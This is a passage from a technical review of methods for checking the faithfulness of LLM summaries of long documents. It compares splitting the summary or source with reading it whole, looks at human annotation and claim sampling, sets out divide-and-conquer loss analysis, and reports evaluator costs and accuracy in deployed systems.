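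But the 12-point gain probably overstates what a larger model would get from splitting the summary. MiniCheck is designed for short statements, and it had to find support for the entire summary in one 500-token piece of the source. No single piece could support all 15 sentences of a government report's summary, even if every sentence was faithful. A model that reads the whole report does not have this problem. On CNN/DailyMail, where the average article nearly fits in one piece, splitting the summary did not help.

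The labels may also favor sentence scores, because the human scores for arXiv and GovReport summaries combine experts' verdicts on single sentences, according to *LongSumEval* (2026). Some of the differences must have other causes, since the two runs still differed by 4.6 points on XSum, where nearly all summaries are one sentence long.

The evidence on whether to split the summary is mixed for large models that read the whole source. In the LongNovel test, GPT-5.2-chat judged summaries of novels about equally well whether they were whole or in segments, while DeepSeek-v3 did much worse with segments. Single verdicts on very long texts seem unreliable. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared models' judgments with experts' on outputs averaging 9,250 tokens. Without further guidance, GPT-5.2 agreed with the experts 46% of the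 time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 60%, averaged over the tasks. Most of these tasks were about overall quality, including style and insight, so the figures are weak evidence about faithfulness alone.

### Do people agree better on small units?

Human annotators also judge either whole summaries or smaller units. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) found 44 papers in which people evaluated summaries of at least 150 words. In 37 of them, annotators judged the whole summary at once.

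Krishna and colleagues compared scoring whole summaries with scoring small units, using 120 summaries of science fiction stories and medical articles, with three annotators per summary. Annotators rated whole summaries on a 100-point scale for stories and a 5-point scale for articles. For the small units, the researchers split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, mostly into clauses. Annotators marked each unit as faithful or unfaithful, and the summary's score was the share of faithful units. The table shows how much annotators' scores for the same summary typically differed, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale.

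| Summaries | Whole summary | Small units |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Medical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Medical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| **Average** | **14.0** | **7.8** |

Part of this improvement comes from averaging, because annotators' disagreements about individual clauses partly cancel out. Two people who score a whole summary can notice the same errors and still disagree about whether it deserves 60 or 80. The smaller spread therefore doesn't prove that annotators found more errors, but it makes the scores more useful for testing evaluators. On the medical summaries, the uncertainty in an evaluator's correlation with human scores fell from 0.35 to 0.15. Both methods ranked the summarizers in the same order.

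*Averaging Bias* gives more direct evidence that whole-summary labels hide errors. Five open models judged every sentence of summaries from four benchmarks. In 2% to 40% of the summaries that humans had labeled faithful, depending on the benchmark, all five models flagged the same sentence or each flagged at least one. An annotator reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful.

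The evidence is weaker for long summaries. In DiverSumm, only 7% of the faithful summaries were suspicious in this way, and the annotator confirmed 5 of 10 flagged sentences. The benchmarks also used different annotation procedures, so some hidden errors may come from how researchers converted the original annotations into a single label.

Annotators still needed the whole source when they checked summaries in small units. In another LongEval experiment, annotators checked units from story summaries, half of which contained a planted error. For some annotators, a program highlighted the source sentences it had matched to each unit. Others saw highlights that the researchers had chosen by hand, and the rest saw none. Accuracy was 92% with either kind of highlight and 93% without. Highlights saved time on the first few units, but the advantage disappeared as annotators got to know the story.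 Nearly all the annotators who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the entire source first.

### What happens when people check only part of a summary?

Judging every clause of a long summary takes time, so Krishna and colleagues tested whether judging a random sample would be enough. Scores based on half of the clauses had a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 with scores based on all of them, but the spread between annotators rose by 30% to 40%. For the medical summaries, checking 30% of the clauses or fewer gave a larger spread than rating the summary as a whole.

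Checking only a sample of claims works less well when errors are rare. If one of a summary's 30 claims is false, checking a random half misses it 50% of the time. If three are false, it misses all three about 11% of the time. Krishna and colleagues acknowledged this limit but considered it unimportant for the summarizers of the time, which made many errors, more than current summarizers do.

Sampling could also have affected the labels that Bishop and colleagues used to test LongDocFACTScore. Their experts judged three sentences per summary, and the medical summaries averaged nine. If one sentence in nine was unsupported, a random choice of three would miss it two times out of three. Zhong and Litman suspect that the sampling made the labels less accurate.

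The position of errors in a summary also matters if people check only the beginning. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize Wikipedia texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The long summaries were up to 30% as long as the source. A language model split each summary into small facts, and an entailment model scored each fact against single source sentences under the maximum rule. The researchers divided each summary into five equal parts. The table gives the average scores for two of the models across all eight source lengths, on a scale of 0 to 100.

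| Part of the summary | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 74.5 | 79.5 |
| Second | 71.4 | 82.4 |
| Third | 69.4 | 84.4 |
| Fourth | 67.1 | 84.1 |
| Last fifth | 62.3 | 82.1 |

Llama's scores fell steadily, and GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B also tended to do worst at the end, but Mistral did not. Llama's scores also fell in summaries of scientific papers, medical papers and government reports.

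The scoring method may exaggerate the decline, because a faithful closing statement that draws on several source sentences would score low. Human-written summaries of news articles did not show the same drop at the end, which suggests the method does not explain the whole decline. Yang and colleagues suspect that models rely more on their own earlier output as a summary grows. When Llama summarized the source in chunks and then merged the results, the gap between the last fifth of the summary and the rest shrank from 10.3 points to 2.0.

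The evidence from other studies is mixed on how general the pattern is. Belem and Maekawa (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, also found more hallucinations towards the end of multi-document summaries, but *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports no systematic rise in a collection of other long model outputs.

Checking only the first fifth of each summary would have overestimated Llama's average score by about 6 points and underestimated Mistral's by 3. A random sample of claims avoids this bias on average, wherever the errors are. Drawing some claims from every part of the summary also ensures that no sample leaves out the end.

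### What a sentence loses on its own

A sentence can become unclear when an evaluator sees it alone. Claim B in the library example begins with "It", so without the previous sentence, an evaluator can't tell whether the library or something else stayed shut for six months.

Evaluators often have a language model rewrite claims so that each makes sense alone, but this does not always work. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims a model had extracted under this instruction and found that 13 (3.2%) still needed context. At that rate, a summary with 30 claims would contain about one such claim. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) argues that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict. By that standard, fewer than 3.2% of verdicts may be at risk.

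Adding context to a claim makes errors harder to locate. Suppose the rewritten claim is "The Alder Street library, which closed in March for roof repairs, reopened on 10 September." If an evaluator rejects it, the user can't tell whether the error is in the closing date, the reason or the reopening date. *Molecular Facts* (2024) describes this problem and recommends adding only as much context as the claim needs.

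True sentences can also mislead when they appear together. A summary might state that new beams added €90,000 to the library's bill and that the work stopped for five weeks. Both statements are true, but a reader could conclude that the work stopped because of the cost, when it stopped because of rot.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) presents a benchmark of such cases, built from 1,303 summaries of book chapters and television episodes. GPT-4o mini divided each summary into events, the researchers shuffled them, and the model wrote a new summary in the new order. The events stayed the same, but their order suggested different causes. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for telling the correct summaries from the misleading ones.

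| Evaluator | What it judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Whole summary | 64.2 |
| FactScore with GPT-4o mini | Single facts | 50.5 |
| AlignScore | Single sentences | 56.6 |
| SummaC (simpler version) | Single sentences | 51.6 |

GPT-4o mini did no better than guessing when it judged each fact alone. It did better, but still poorly, when it judged the whole summary. Checking the order of events as well as the facts let Zheng and colleagues improve on existing claim-by-claim methods by more than 8 points. Another way to keep the context is to give the model the whole summary but ask for a verdict on each sentence, as Zhong and Litman did with GPT-4o. The prompt would still need a question about the order and causes of events.

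### Do strong models benefit from splitting claims?

Many evaluators go further and split sentences into single facts. In *MiniCheck*, this barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on smaller models. Each sentence usually contained two to four facts, so checking them separately cost two to four times as much.

Zhang (2026) tested newer models in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*. Each model received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and judged the candidate in a single call. One prompt told the model to list the candidate's claims and check each against the reference. The other gave it a list of criteria and told it not to split the answer. The table gives accuracy on two of the three datasets, one in which the bad answers contradicted the reference and one in which they left out part of it.

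| Model | Contradictions: claims listed | Contradictions: judged whole | Omissions: claims listed | Omissions: judged whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5% | 97.0% | 77.8% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 94.5% | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 96.8% | 56.5% | 72.0% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3% | 93.0% | 55.0% | 69.8% |

Listing an answer's claims does not reveal what the answer leaves out, which explains the losses in the last two columns. The results on contradictions are more relevant here, because an omission doesn't make a summary unfaithful. Listing the claims improved those results by 0.5 to 3.3 points, but the gain was statistically significant only for Sonnet and Gemini. The answers and references were short, so the test doesn't show whether the gain would be larger for a summary of 30 claims.

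Splitting can also do harm. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) reports that breaking numerical claims into sub-questions lowered accuracy, mainly because some sub-questions led the model to reason about side issues. Splitting was also redundant because the model already covered different aspects of a claim when it could try several lines of reasoning. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out that a bad split can make the final verdict wrong even if the evaluator judges every part correctly.

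The method of splitting also affects the results. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), training a small model to split claims raised the whole system's F1 score by 2.6 points, while using a 405-billion-parameter model instead of a 70-billion-parameter one added only 0.2. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls the evidence on splitting mixed. It found no published criterion guaranteeing that the smaller claims are all true exactly when the original claim is.

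### How much of the gain comes from cutting the source?

Some of the improvement that researchers credit to segmentation comes from splitting the summary rather than the source. In Zhong and Litman's results, MiniCheck's average on DiverSumm rose from 55.8 to 68.0 when it scored sentences separately, and then to 68.4 when they also cut the source at discourse boundaries. Splitting the summary accounted for 12.2 of the 12.6 points gained. GPT-4o and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which judged each sentence against an undivided source, scored 67.5 and 68.4.

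These figures show that an evaluator can reach the same average without splitting the source, provided it has a large enough context window and judges the summary's sentences separately. Whether MiniCheck could have done so is not tested, since the figures compare two ways of splitting the source for it, and most of these documents were too long for it to process whole.

LongDocFACTScore's advantage over BARTScore may also come from splitting the summary, since BARTScore judged the whole summary at once. The advantage was 0.22 in Kendall's tau on Bishop and colleagues' medical summaries and 0.12 on their physical science summaries. Splitting only the summary raised MiniCheck's tau by more, from 0.27 to 0.56 on the medical set and from 0.38 to 0.53 on the physical science set. Splitting the summary could therefore account for all of LongDocFACTScore's advantage, although MiniCheck and LongDocFACTScore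 use different scoring models.

The opening example in the SummaC paper splits both the document and the summary, so checking the unsupported summary sentence separately against the whole document might have been enough to expose it.

This problem does not affect the comparisons that tested GPT-4o and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on whole and split sources, because the evaluators judged each summary sentence separately in both conditions. Splitting the source did not improve GPT-4o's performance overall and usually made Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's worse. For evaluators that can read the whole source, the evidence for splitting the summary is therefore stronger than the evidence for splitting the source, but it comes mainly from small models and human annotators.

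## When should dividing a document beat reading it whole?

Dividing a document should beat reading it whole when the long text reduces a model's accuracy more than division does. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, split the loss from division into three parts and worked out when division must be more accurate. They tested the idea with models from 2024 on six tasks, none of which was a faithfulness check.

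### Three ways to lose accuracy

In their system, several "worker" models each process one piece of the text, and a "manager" model combines the answers. The share of the ideal score that the system keeps is a product of three ratios:

share kept = *r*<sub>division</sub> × *r*<sub>combining</sub> × *r*<sub>pieces</sub>

- *r*<sub>division</sub> is what would remain if every worker and the manager were perfect. It is below 1 when the cuts separate information that the task needs together.
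- *r*<sub>combining</sub> is the share of that score that remains with the real manager and perfect workers.
- *r*<sub>pieces</sub> is the share that then remains with the real workers, who make mistakes on their pieces.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of losses, each of which is zero if nothing is lost:

−ln(share kept) = *L*<sub>division</sub> + *L*<sub>combining</sub> + *L*<sub>pieces</sub>

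Suppose an evaluator has to judge 1,000 claims. Splitting the document separates the evidence needed for 50 of them, so even perfect judgments on the pieces, perfectly combined, would get only 950 right. Using the actual combining rule lowers this to 912, and mistakes in judging the pieces lower it further to 821. The ratios of each count to the one before it are 0.95, 0.96 and 0.90, and their product is 0.821. The losses, which are the negative natural logarithms of these ratios, are 0.051, 0.041 and 0.105, and they add up to 0.197.

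A better model for the pieces could raise the result to at most 912 claims judged correctly. If another model read the whole document and judged 920 correctly, this divided system could match it only with different cuts or a different combining rule.

### Why a crossover length follows

The central proposition assumes that a single model's loss grows faster than linearly with the length of the text, so that doubling the length more than doubles the loss. It also assumes that the divided system's loss per piece stays below a fixed bound as long as no piece exceeds a certain size. Under these assumptions, dividing a text gives a lower loss than reading it whole whenever the text is long enough.

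The reason is that a text of *T* tokens has about *T*/*L*<sub>0</sub> pieces of *L*<sub>0</sub> tokens. If each piece adds a loss of at most *b*, the divided system loses at most *bT*/*L*<sub>0</sub>, which grows only linearly. The single model loses at least *cT*<sup>α</sup>, where *c* is a constant and α is greater than 1. The second expression overtakes the first at

*T* = (*b* / *cL*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>1/(α − 1)</sup>

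In this invented example, the single model's loss is 0.01 at 10,000 tokens and grows with the square of the length. The divided system uses pieces of 10,000 tokens and has a loss of 0.05 per piece.

| Length in tokens | Single model's loss | Score kept | Divided system's loss | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.04 | 96% | 0.10 | 90% |
| 50,000 | 0.25 | 78% | 0.25 | 78% |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 37% | 0.50 | 61% |

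Dividing the document starts to beat reading it whole at 50,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens the divided system is clearly better, but it still falls 39% short of the ideal score. The proposition is only about which method does better on a long text, and the better method may still be too inaccurate to use.

If the single model's loss stayed at 0.01 at every length, it would keep 99% of the score and the divided system would never overtake it. The proposition therefore implies nothing about a model whose accuracy barely drops up to the length being checked. Such a model might fail on longer texts, but that wouldn't matter to someone checking shorter ones.

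Xu and colleagues measured both kinds of curve in a task where a model had to return the value stored under a given key in a long list. GPT-4o answered perfectly at every length from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, so dividing the list could not have helped it. The accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, fell from 88% at 8,000 tokens to 66% at 16,000 and 24% at 32,000. The negative logarithm of its accuracy more than tripled with each doubling of length, as the first assumption requires.

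GPT-4o did lose accuracy with length when it had to find, for example, the second smallest number in a list. It scored 67% at 1,000 tokens, 54% at 64,000 and 33% at 128,000. Between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, the loss due to length more than tripled. Total loss less than doubled, from 0.62 to 1.11, because it includes about 0.40 that was already present at 1,000 tokens.

On a yes-or-no faithfulness check, an evaluator that guesses has a balanced accuracy of 50%, so its loss should level off at about 0.69 (−ln 0.5) as documents get longer. The first assumption, that loss grows faster than linearly with length, can therefore hold only over a limited range of lengths. Dividing the document may start to beat reading it whole within that range, but this isn't guaranteed.

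### Which tasks gained from division

The next table compares reading the whole input with dividing it, for inputs of 128,000 tokens. The first score in each cell is for the model reading the whole input. The second is the best of seven divided runs, with pieces of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure word overlap for summaries, F1 for free-form answers, and accuracy for everything else.

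| Task | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a value by its key | 0.60, 1.00 | 0.15, 1.00 |
| Find the *k*th largest or smallest number | 0.11, 0.55 | 0.09, 0.57 |
| Answer questions in free form | 0.23, 0.42 | 0.56, 0.63 |
| Answer questions with four choices | 0.31, 0.48 | 0.23, 0.46 |
| Summarize a text | 0.13, 0.15 | 0.19, 0.28 |
| Name a masked speaker | 0.19, 0.18 | 0.18, 0.17 |

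Division helped most on the first two tasks, which break up easily. When the number task was divided, both models beat GPT-4o's score of 0.33 on the whole list. The gains on the next three tasks are less certain, because the table shows scores for the best of seven piece sizes, picked after the fact. Llama's free-form answers beat its whole-text score at only one of the seven sizes.

Dividing the text helped neither model on the last task, in which a script hides one character's name and the model has to work out who is speaking. The clues are in how the characters talk to and about one another across many scenes, so a worker with one piece may not have enough of them. A manager that receives only the workers' guesses can't recover the missing clues. Llama's score rose from 0.04 with pieces of 1,000 tokens to 0.17 with pieces of 64,000, as one would expect if division lowered the scores.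 Reading the script whole didn't produce good scores either, so the task was also hard for other reasons.

Overlapping neighboring pieces by 1,000 tokens did not help Llama with masked speakers, and with 16,000-token pieces it lowered the free-form score from 0.63 to 0.54. An overlap rejoins text on either side of a cut, but it can't bring together clues from distant scenes.

The number task shows how combining results badly can ruin good work on the pieces. If each worker returns the second smallest number in its piece, the manager may never receive the second smallest number overall, because that could be the smallest in its piece. Together AI's *Plan, divide, and conquer* (2026), an account of the same research, describes a "planner" model that fixes this by rewriting the instructions to ask each worker for its two smallest numbers.

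### Choosing a piece size from a few documents

Smaller pieces are easier for the workers, but they separate more information. Xu and colleagues expected the score to rise and then fall as pieces get larger. If so, a few documents might be enough to find the best size. They tried each size on three, five or ten randomly chosen documents and compared the best-scoring size with the result of a full search.

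For free-form questions, all three models tested got their best available scores with five documents: 0.42 for GPT-4o mini, 0.63 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.48 for Qwen2.5-72B. With three documents, the scores were lower, at 0.38, 0.55 and 0.40. For summaries, five documents were enough for Qwen, but Llama needed ten to go from 0.24 to its best score of 0.28.

Together AI says five samples are enough, which is a little optimistic given Llama's result. The scores also don't always have a single peak across piece sizes. On the four-choice questions, Llama scored 0.46 with 4,000-token pieces, 0.26 with 16,000-token pieces and 0.31 with 64,000-token pieces.

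### What later tests add

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, extend the argument to tasks that a model carries out step by step. After a few steps, a new agent (a fresh run of the model) takes over, starting from a short note written by the previous one. Each handoff loses some information, so dividing the task helps only if it avoids a greater loss from length. They prove that if accuracy does not change with length, a single agent does at least as well as a series of agents at every length and piece size.

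They also tested whether measuring these two losses can predict which system wins. The model gpt-oss-20b had to keep a running balance through a ledger in which some entries referred back to earlier ones. Both systems worked on the same 100 ledgers of each length. The single agent got about 3% of steps wrong when its input was under 2,000 tokens and 71% when it was over 36,000. They used these error rates and a separate measurement of handover loss to calculate that division should start to win at about 10 transactions. The calculation used none of the divided system's results, but the error rates came from the same single-agent runs as the table below, and they chose the method of analysis only after all the runs were complete.

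| Transactions | Correct final balance, single agent | Correct final balance, new agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

Dividing the ledgers beat reading them whole at all three lengths, which matches the calculation. Even the shortest ledgers were longer than the calculated length at which division starts to do better, so the experiment doesn't test that crossover point.

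In another test of the same model, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of unrelated text before arithmetic problems. The share of wrong numbers stayed near 5%, but the share of responses without the required answer line rose from 0% to 25.5%, so whether the curve was flat depended on what counted as a failure. An evaluator's curve should therefore be based on its verdicts on claims, since a test of another skill might produce a different curve.

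Two studies of stronger models disagree about when dividing a text starts to help. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) kept the text outside the prompt and let GPT-5 write code to search it, split it and send pieces to GPT-5 mini. When GPT-5 instead read the whole text, it did well at finding one fact in a long text. But when the answer depended on nearly every line of a 131,000-token text, it scored 44%, compared with 56% for the divided system. When the answer depended on pairs of lines, it scored almost zero at only 32,000 tokens, while the divided system scored 58%. On these tests, the divided system consistently scored higher beyond about 16,000 tokens.

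In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) tested the same method on a wider range of tasks. On inputs below about 131,000 tokens, it often did worse than having the same model read everything. It helped more with code and structured data than with questions about documents and dialogues, which are closer to faithfulness checks. Even where the method does better, dividing the text may not be the reason, because the model can also use code to search and count. In their replication of the 131,000-token test, GPT-5 scored 53% with calls to a second model and 50.5% without them.

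### The four kinds of claim

The analysis below applies the framework to faithfulness checks and is not a finding of Xu and colleagues. It assumes an evaluator that scores a claim against each piece and keeps the highest score. The letters refer to the claims about the council's report on the library.

| Where the evidence lies | Largest loss | What division needs in order to win |
|---|---|---|
| In one passage (claim A) | Errors on the pieces | A model that overlooks the passage in a long text |
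| In several passages (claim B) | The division itself | Pieces that contain all the passages, or workers that pass on facts |
| In the whole document (claim C) | Combining | A different question for the workers and a different rule |
| Nowhere (claim F) | Errors on the pieces | A very low error rate on each piece |

The evidence for claim A, that the library closed in March for roof repairs, is in one passage, so some piece will almost certainly contain all of it. The maximum rule uses the highest-scoring piece, so errors on the other pieces can't cause a rejection. Dividing the report is better if the model recognizes the evidence more often in a short piece than in the full report. Llama-3.1-70B's rise from 0.15 to 1.00 on key lookup suggests that this gain could once have been large. It should be small for leading models of late 2026, which find single passages almost every time.

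The closing and reopening dates that support claim B are many pages apart, so if each piece were checked separately, the claim would be rejected even if every verdict were correct. *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (2026) defines a task's evidence span as the shortest continuous stretch of text that contains everything needed. A piece shorter than the span can't hold all the evidence. Claim B needs only two sentences, but they are so far apart that any piece containing both would be nearly the whole report.

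*ChunkRank* (2026) found that splitting documents lowered accuracy on questions that combine facts, but not on questions about single facts. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered questions from whole documents and from pieces, where the first non-empty answer from any piece counted as the result. On two sets of single-fact questions, using pieces instead of whole documents changed its score from 35% to 36% and from 57% to 59%. On questions that combine facts, its score fell from 55.1% to 34.6%. The documents for those questions averaged only about 1,300 tokens, and the researchers deliberately cut them into 256-token pieces, so the size of the drop may not carry over to long reports.

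An evaluator can avoid much of this loss if its workers return facts instead of verdicts. One worker could report the closing date and another the reopening date, and the manager could calculate the six months between them. The risk then moves to the combining step, because a worker might leave out a date the manager needs. The notes in the ledger experiment similarly carried earlier amounts forward to the agent that needed them.

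Claim C, that rot is the only cause of delay the council reports, depends on the whole document, but the maximum rule would accept it as soon as one page mentions rot. As with the second smallest number, the remedy is to change what the workers return. If each worker reports any other cause of delay in its piece, one such report is enough to reject the claim. The main danger is then that a worker wrongly reports another cause in one of the many pieces. GPT-5 has had trouble with questions that depend on every line, which suggests that dividing the document could help here, but newer models such as Claude Mythos 5 have done far better at searching an entire input.

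The report contains no evidence for claim F, that visitors complained, so dividing it can't remove any. But each piece gives the model another chance to accept the claim wrongly. Suppose a model wrongly accepts 10% of such claims when it reads the whole report. With 20 pieces and independent errors, dividing the report would do better only if the model wrongly accepted fewer than about 0.5% of them on each piece. This limit is higher if the errors tend to fall on the same claims.

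A summary usually contains several of these kinds of claim, so no single piece size will suit all of it. This also makes choosing a size from five documents less reliable. If nearly all the claims in the sample have their evidence in one passage, small pieces could look best and then fail on claims like B. The sample would need labeled claims of every kind, including enough unfaithful ones to reveal false acceptances, and current summarizers may not produce these from five documents.

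## What do working evaluation systems do, and what does each choice cost?

People who build evaluators for daily use must weigh cost and speed as well as accuracy. Some recent systems select a few passages for each claim, others give the model the whole document, and others keep the document outside the prompt and let the model search it. Selecting passages used to be by far the cheapest option. At current prices, checking 30 claims against a 100,000-token source in one prompt costs less than judging each claim against five selected passages.

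### Selecting passages to save money

Deep research agents are AI systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checks the claims in such reports as follows.

1. A model extracts the claims and finds the source for each. Only 62.5% of the checkable claims have a citation of their own. For the others, the model looks for an earlier sentence whose citation also covers the claim, which raises the share it can check to about 91%.
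2. A program cuts the cited page into pieces of about 1,000 tokens and selects the two most similar to the claim.
3. GPT-5-mini reads the selected pieces in their original order and judges up to 20 claims about the same page in one prompt.

The model sees the selected pieces together, so if the search found both dates in the library example, the model could check claim B, that the library stayed shut for just over six months. The maximum rule would not allow this check.

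Han and colleagues select passages because long documents are expensive to process and irrelevant text can mislead the model. They write that selection cuts token costs by more than 80% while maintaining or improving accuracy, but their own test on human-labeled claims shows a smaller saving and some loss of accuracy.

| What GPT-5-mini read | Claims per prompt | F1 | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
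| Whole documents | 1 | 87.3 | $12.84 |
| Whole documents | 10 | 90.9 | $3.65 |
| Whole documents | 20 | 91.6 | $3.46 |
| Two selected pieces | 20 | 87.3 | $0.95 |
| Four selected pieces | 20 | 88.7 | $1.28 |

With 20 claims per prompt, selecting two pieces cut the cost by 73% but lowered F1 by more than 4 points. Overall, the cost fell 93%, from $12.84 to $0.95, but about four-fifths of that saving came from putting 20 claims in one prompt.

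Going from two pieces to four raised accuracy from 77.0% to 79.3% and increased cost by 35%. The test has only 87 claims, so the gain is two more claims judged correctly. Han and colleagues made the same comparison with two search methods and three levels of reasoning effort. Four pieces did better in four of the six combinations, equally well in one and worse in one.

The advantage of whole documents is also small in absolute terms. The F1 scores imply that the model accepted 71 of the 82 supported claims with whole documents and 65 with two pieces. The documents were probably long, though, because $12.84 per 1,000 claims would buy about 50,000 input tokens per claim at GPT-5-mini's price of $0.25 per million.

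Only five of the 87 claims were unsupported, so the test shows almost nothing about catching errors. An evaluator that accepted every claim would have an F1 of 97. Han and colleagues therefore made a second test set by negating supported claims or changing their numbers. Accuracy on this set was 88.5% with two pieces and 89.6% with four, but they give no result for whole documents. Each altered claim is contradicted by a passage in the source that a similarity search should find easily, but there is no such passage for claims like F, that visitors complained.

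### Sending only doubtful claims to a large model

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) also check research agents, including the claims an agent makes while it is still working. They say that checking every claim against every full document is too expensive and too sensitive to noise. Their system cuts documents into pieces of 15 sentences and selects up to five for each claim. A claim passes if a small entailment model is more than 99% confident that one of these pieces supports it. All other claims go to DeepSeek-V3.2, a large model, so the small model never rejects a claim.

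In a test on two fact-checking datasets, the small model settled about 40% of the claims. The combined system was 94.0% accurate on general claims and 86.2% on scientific ones, compared with 93.3% and 85.9% for the large model alone. These differences are only about five claims out of 659 and one out of 279, so the small model saved money without measurably reducing accuracy. Its confidence was less reliable on scientific claims, where it got 10% of the claims it settled wrong, than on general claims, where it got 1.5% wrong.

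In the same study, accuracy fell when selection missed the evidence. The system only uses pieces that reach a minimum similarity to the claim. Raising that minimum from 0.4 to 0.7 lowered accuracy on the general claims from 95.2% to 80.3%, even though the same models judged the pieces.

Zhan and colleagues chose 15 sentences because accuracy peaked there when they tried lengths from 1 to 20. They ran that test on claims about Wikipedia, so the best length for long reports could differ.

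Larger context windows don't remove the need for selection in this setting, because an agent can open hundreds of documents in one session. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates 2,500 tokens for an average web page and 125,000 for a research paper in PDF form. A million-token window would therefore hold 400 such pages or eight such papers.

### A small model that reads the full document

A chatbot that answers questions about contracts can't keep its users waiting while a large model checks each answer. Small verifiers are fast enough, but many accept only about 8,000 tokens. Liu, He and colleagues extended a small model's input limit to 32,000 tokens in *Fast and Faithful* (2026). The model reads the document, question and answer together, and marks each word of the answer as supported or unsupported. It took 63 milliseconds to check a 24,000-token input on their hardware.

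The test used stories, articles and government reports. A language model wrote answers, and invented passages were inserted into half of them. The 337 inputs averaged about 17,500 tokens. The comparison model was limited to 8,000 tokens, so it received a truncated text in 95% of cases.

| | 32,000-token model | 8,000-token model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inserted errors found (recall) | 0.55 | 0.06 |
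| F1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Reading the whole document worked far better than truncating it, but the long-context model was still a weak evaluator. It missed 45% of the errors, and judging by its scores, fewer than half of its warnings were correct.

Liu and colleagues attribute the shorter-context model's failure to evidence missing from its input, but that explanation is incomplete. Missing evidence should lead a model to flag true statements as unsupported, and an invented statement should look just as unsupported in half a document as in the whole. The shorter-context model instead accepted nearly every statement, so it may have had some other difficulty with these inputs.

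They also argue that splitting the document fails when the evidence spans several sections, and that verdicts from different pieces can conflict. Both objections are reasonable, but the experiment didn't test splitting, so it doesn't show whether their model would do better than a system that splits the document.

A separate test suggests that the model uses only part of its larger window. Liu and colleagues hid a word that the model could recover only from an earlier mention in the same text. The model recovered the word reliably when the earlier mention was up to about 2,000 tokens away and had trouble beyond 4,000. The two dates for claim B could easily be further apart than that.

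The model with the longer window also did somewhat worse on short documents. On a standard benchmark whose longest document has 2,632 tokens, its F1 for finding faulty answers was 77.0%, compared with 79.2% for an existing model with an 8,000-token window.

### Large judges that read everything

FACTS Grounding, a public benchmark by Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), uses large models as judges and gives them the whole document. In each task, the model under test has to answer a request at length, based on a document of up to 32,000 tokens.

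The benchmark's original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it uses three because a judge may favor answers from its own model family. This means paying for three readings of every document. The judges first check whether the answer does what the user asked, so a model can't score well by giving almost no information. They then check whether the document fully supports the answer.

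The second version came out in December 2025 as part of a larger set of benchmarks. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its judges as significantly improved. Of the 15 models listed, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 74.2% of its answers passing. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% and OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%, with margins of error of about 2 points. These scores measure the models as writers, not as judges, and they depend on judges that can be wrong.

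The benchmark uses whole-text evaluation but does not compare it with evaluation by pieces. Its documents are also short enough to fit uncut in even GPT-4o's 128,000-token window.

### What 30 claims cost to check

Suppose an evaluator must check a 30-claim summary against a 100,000-token source. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens for the company's most capable public model. Rereading cached text, which the service has already processed and stored, costs $0.20 per million tokens.

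Storing the text costs 1.25 times the input price if it stays available for five minutes and twice the input price for an hour. Anthropic lists these multipliers for its models in general, and the calculation assumes they apply to Fable 5.2. For comparison, the last column gives the cost with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is cheaper, at $2 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million cached tokens.

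| Arrangement | Source tokens sent | Fable 5.2 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text sent afresh with each claim | 3,000,000 | $24.00 | $6.00 |
| Full text cached for five minutes, one claim per prompt | 100,000 stored, 2,900,000 read again | $1.58 | $0.83 |
| Full text sent once with all 30 claims | 100,000 | $0.80 | $0.20 |
| Five 1,000-token passages for each claim | 150,000 | $1.20 | $0.30 |

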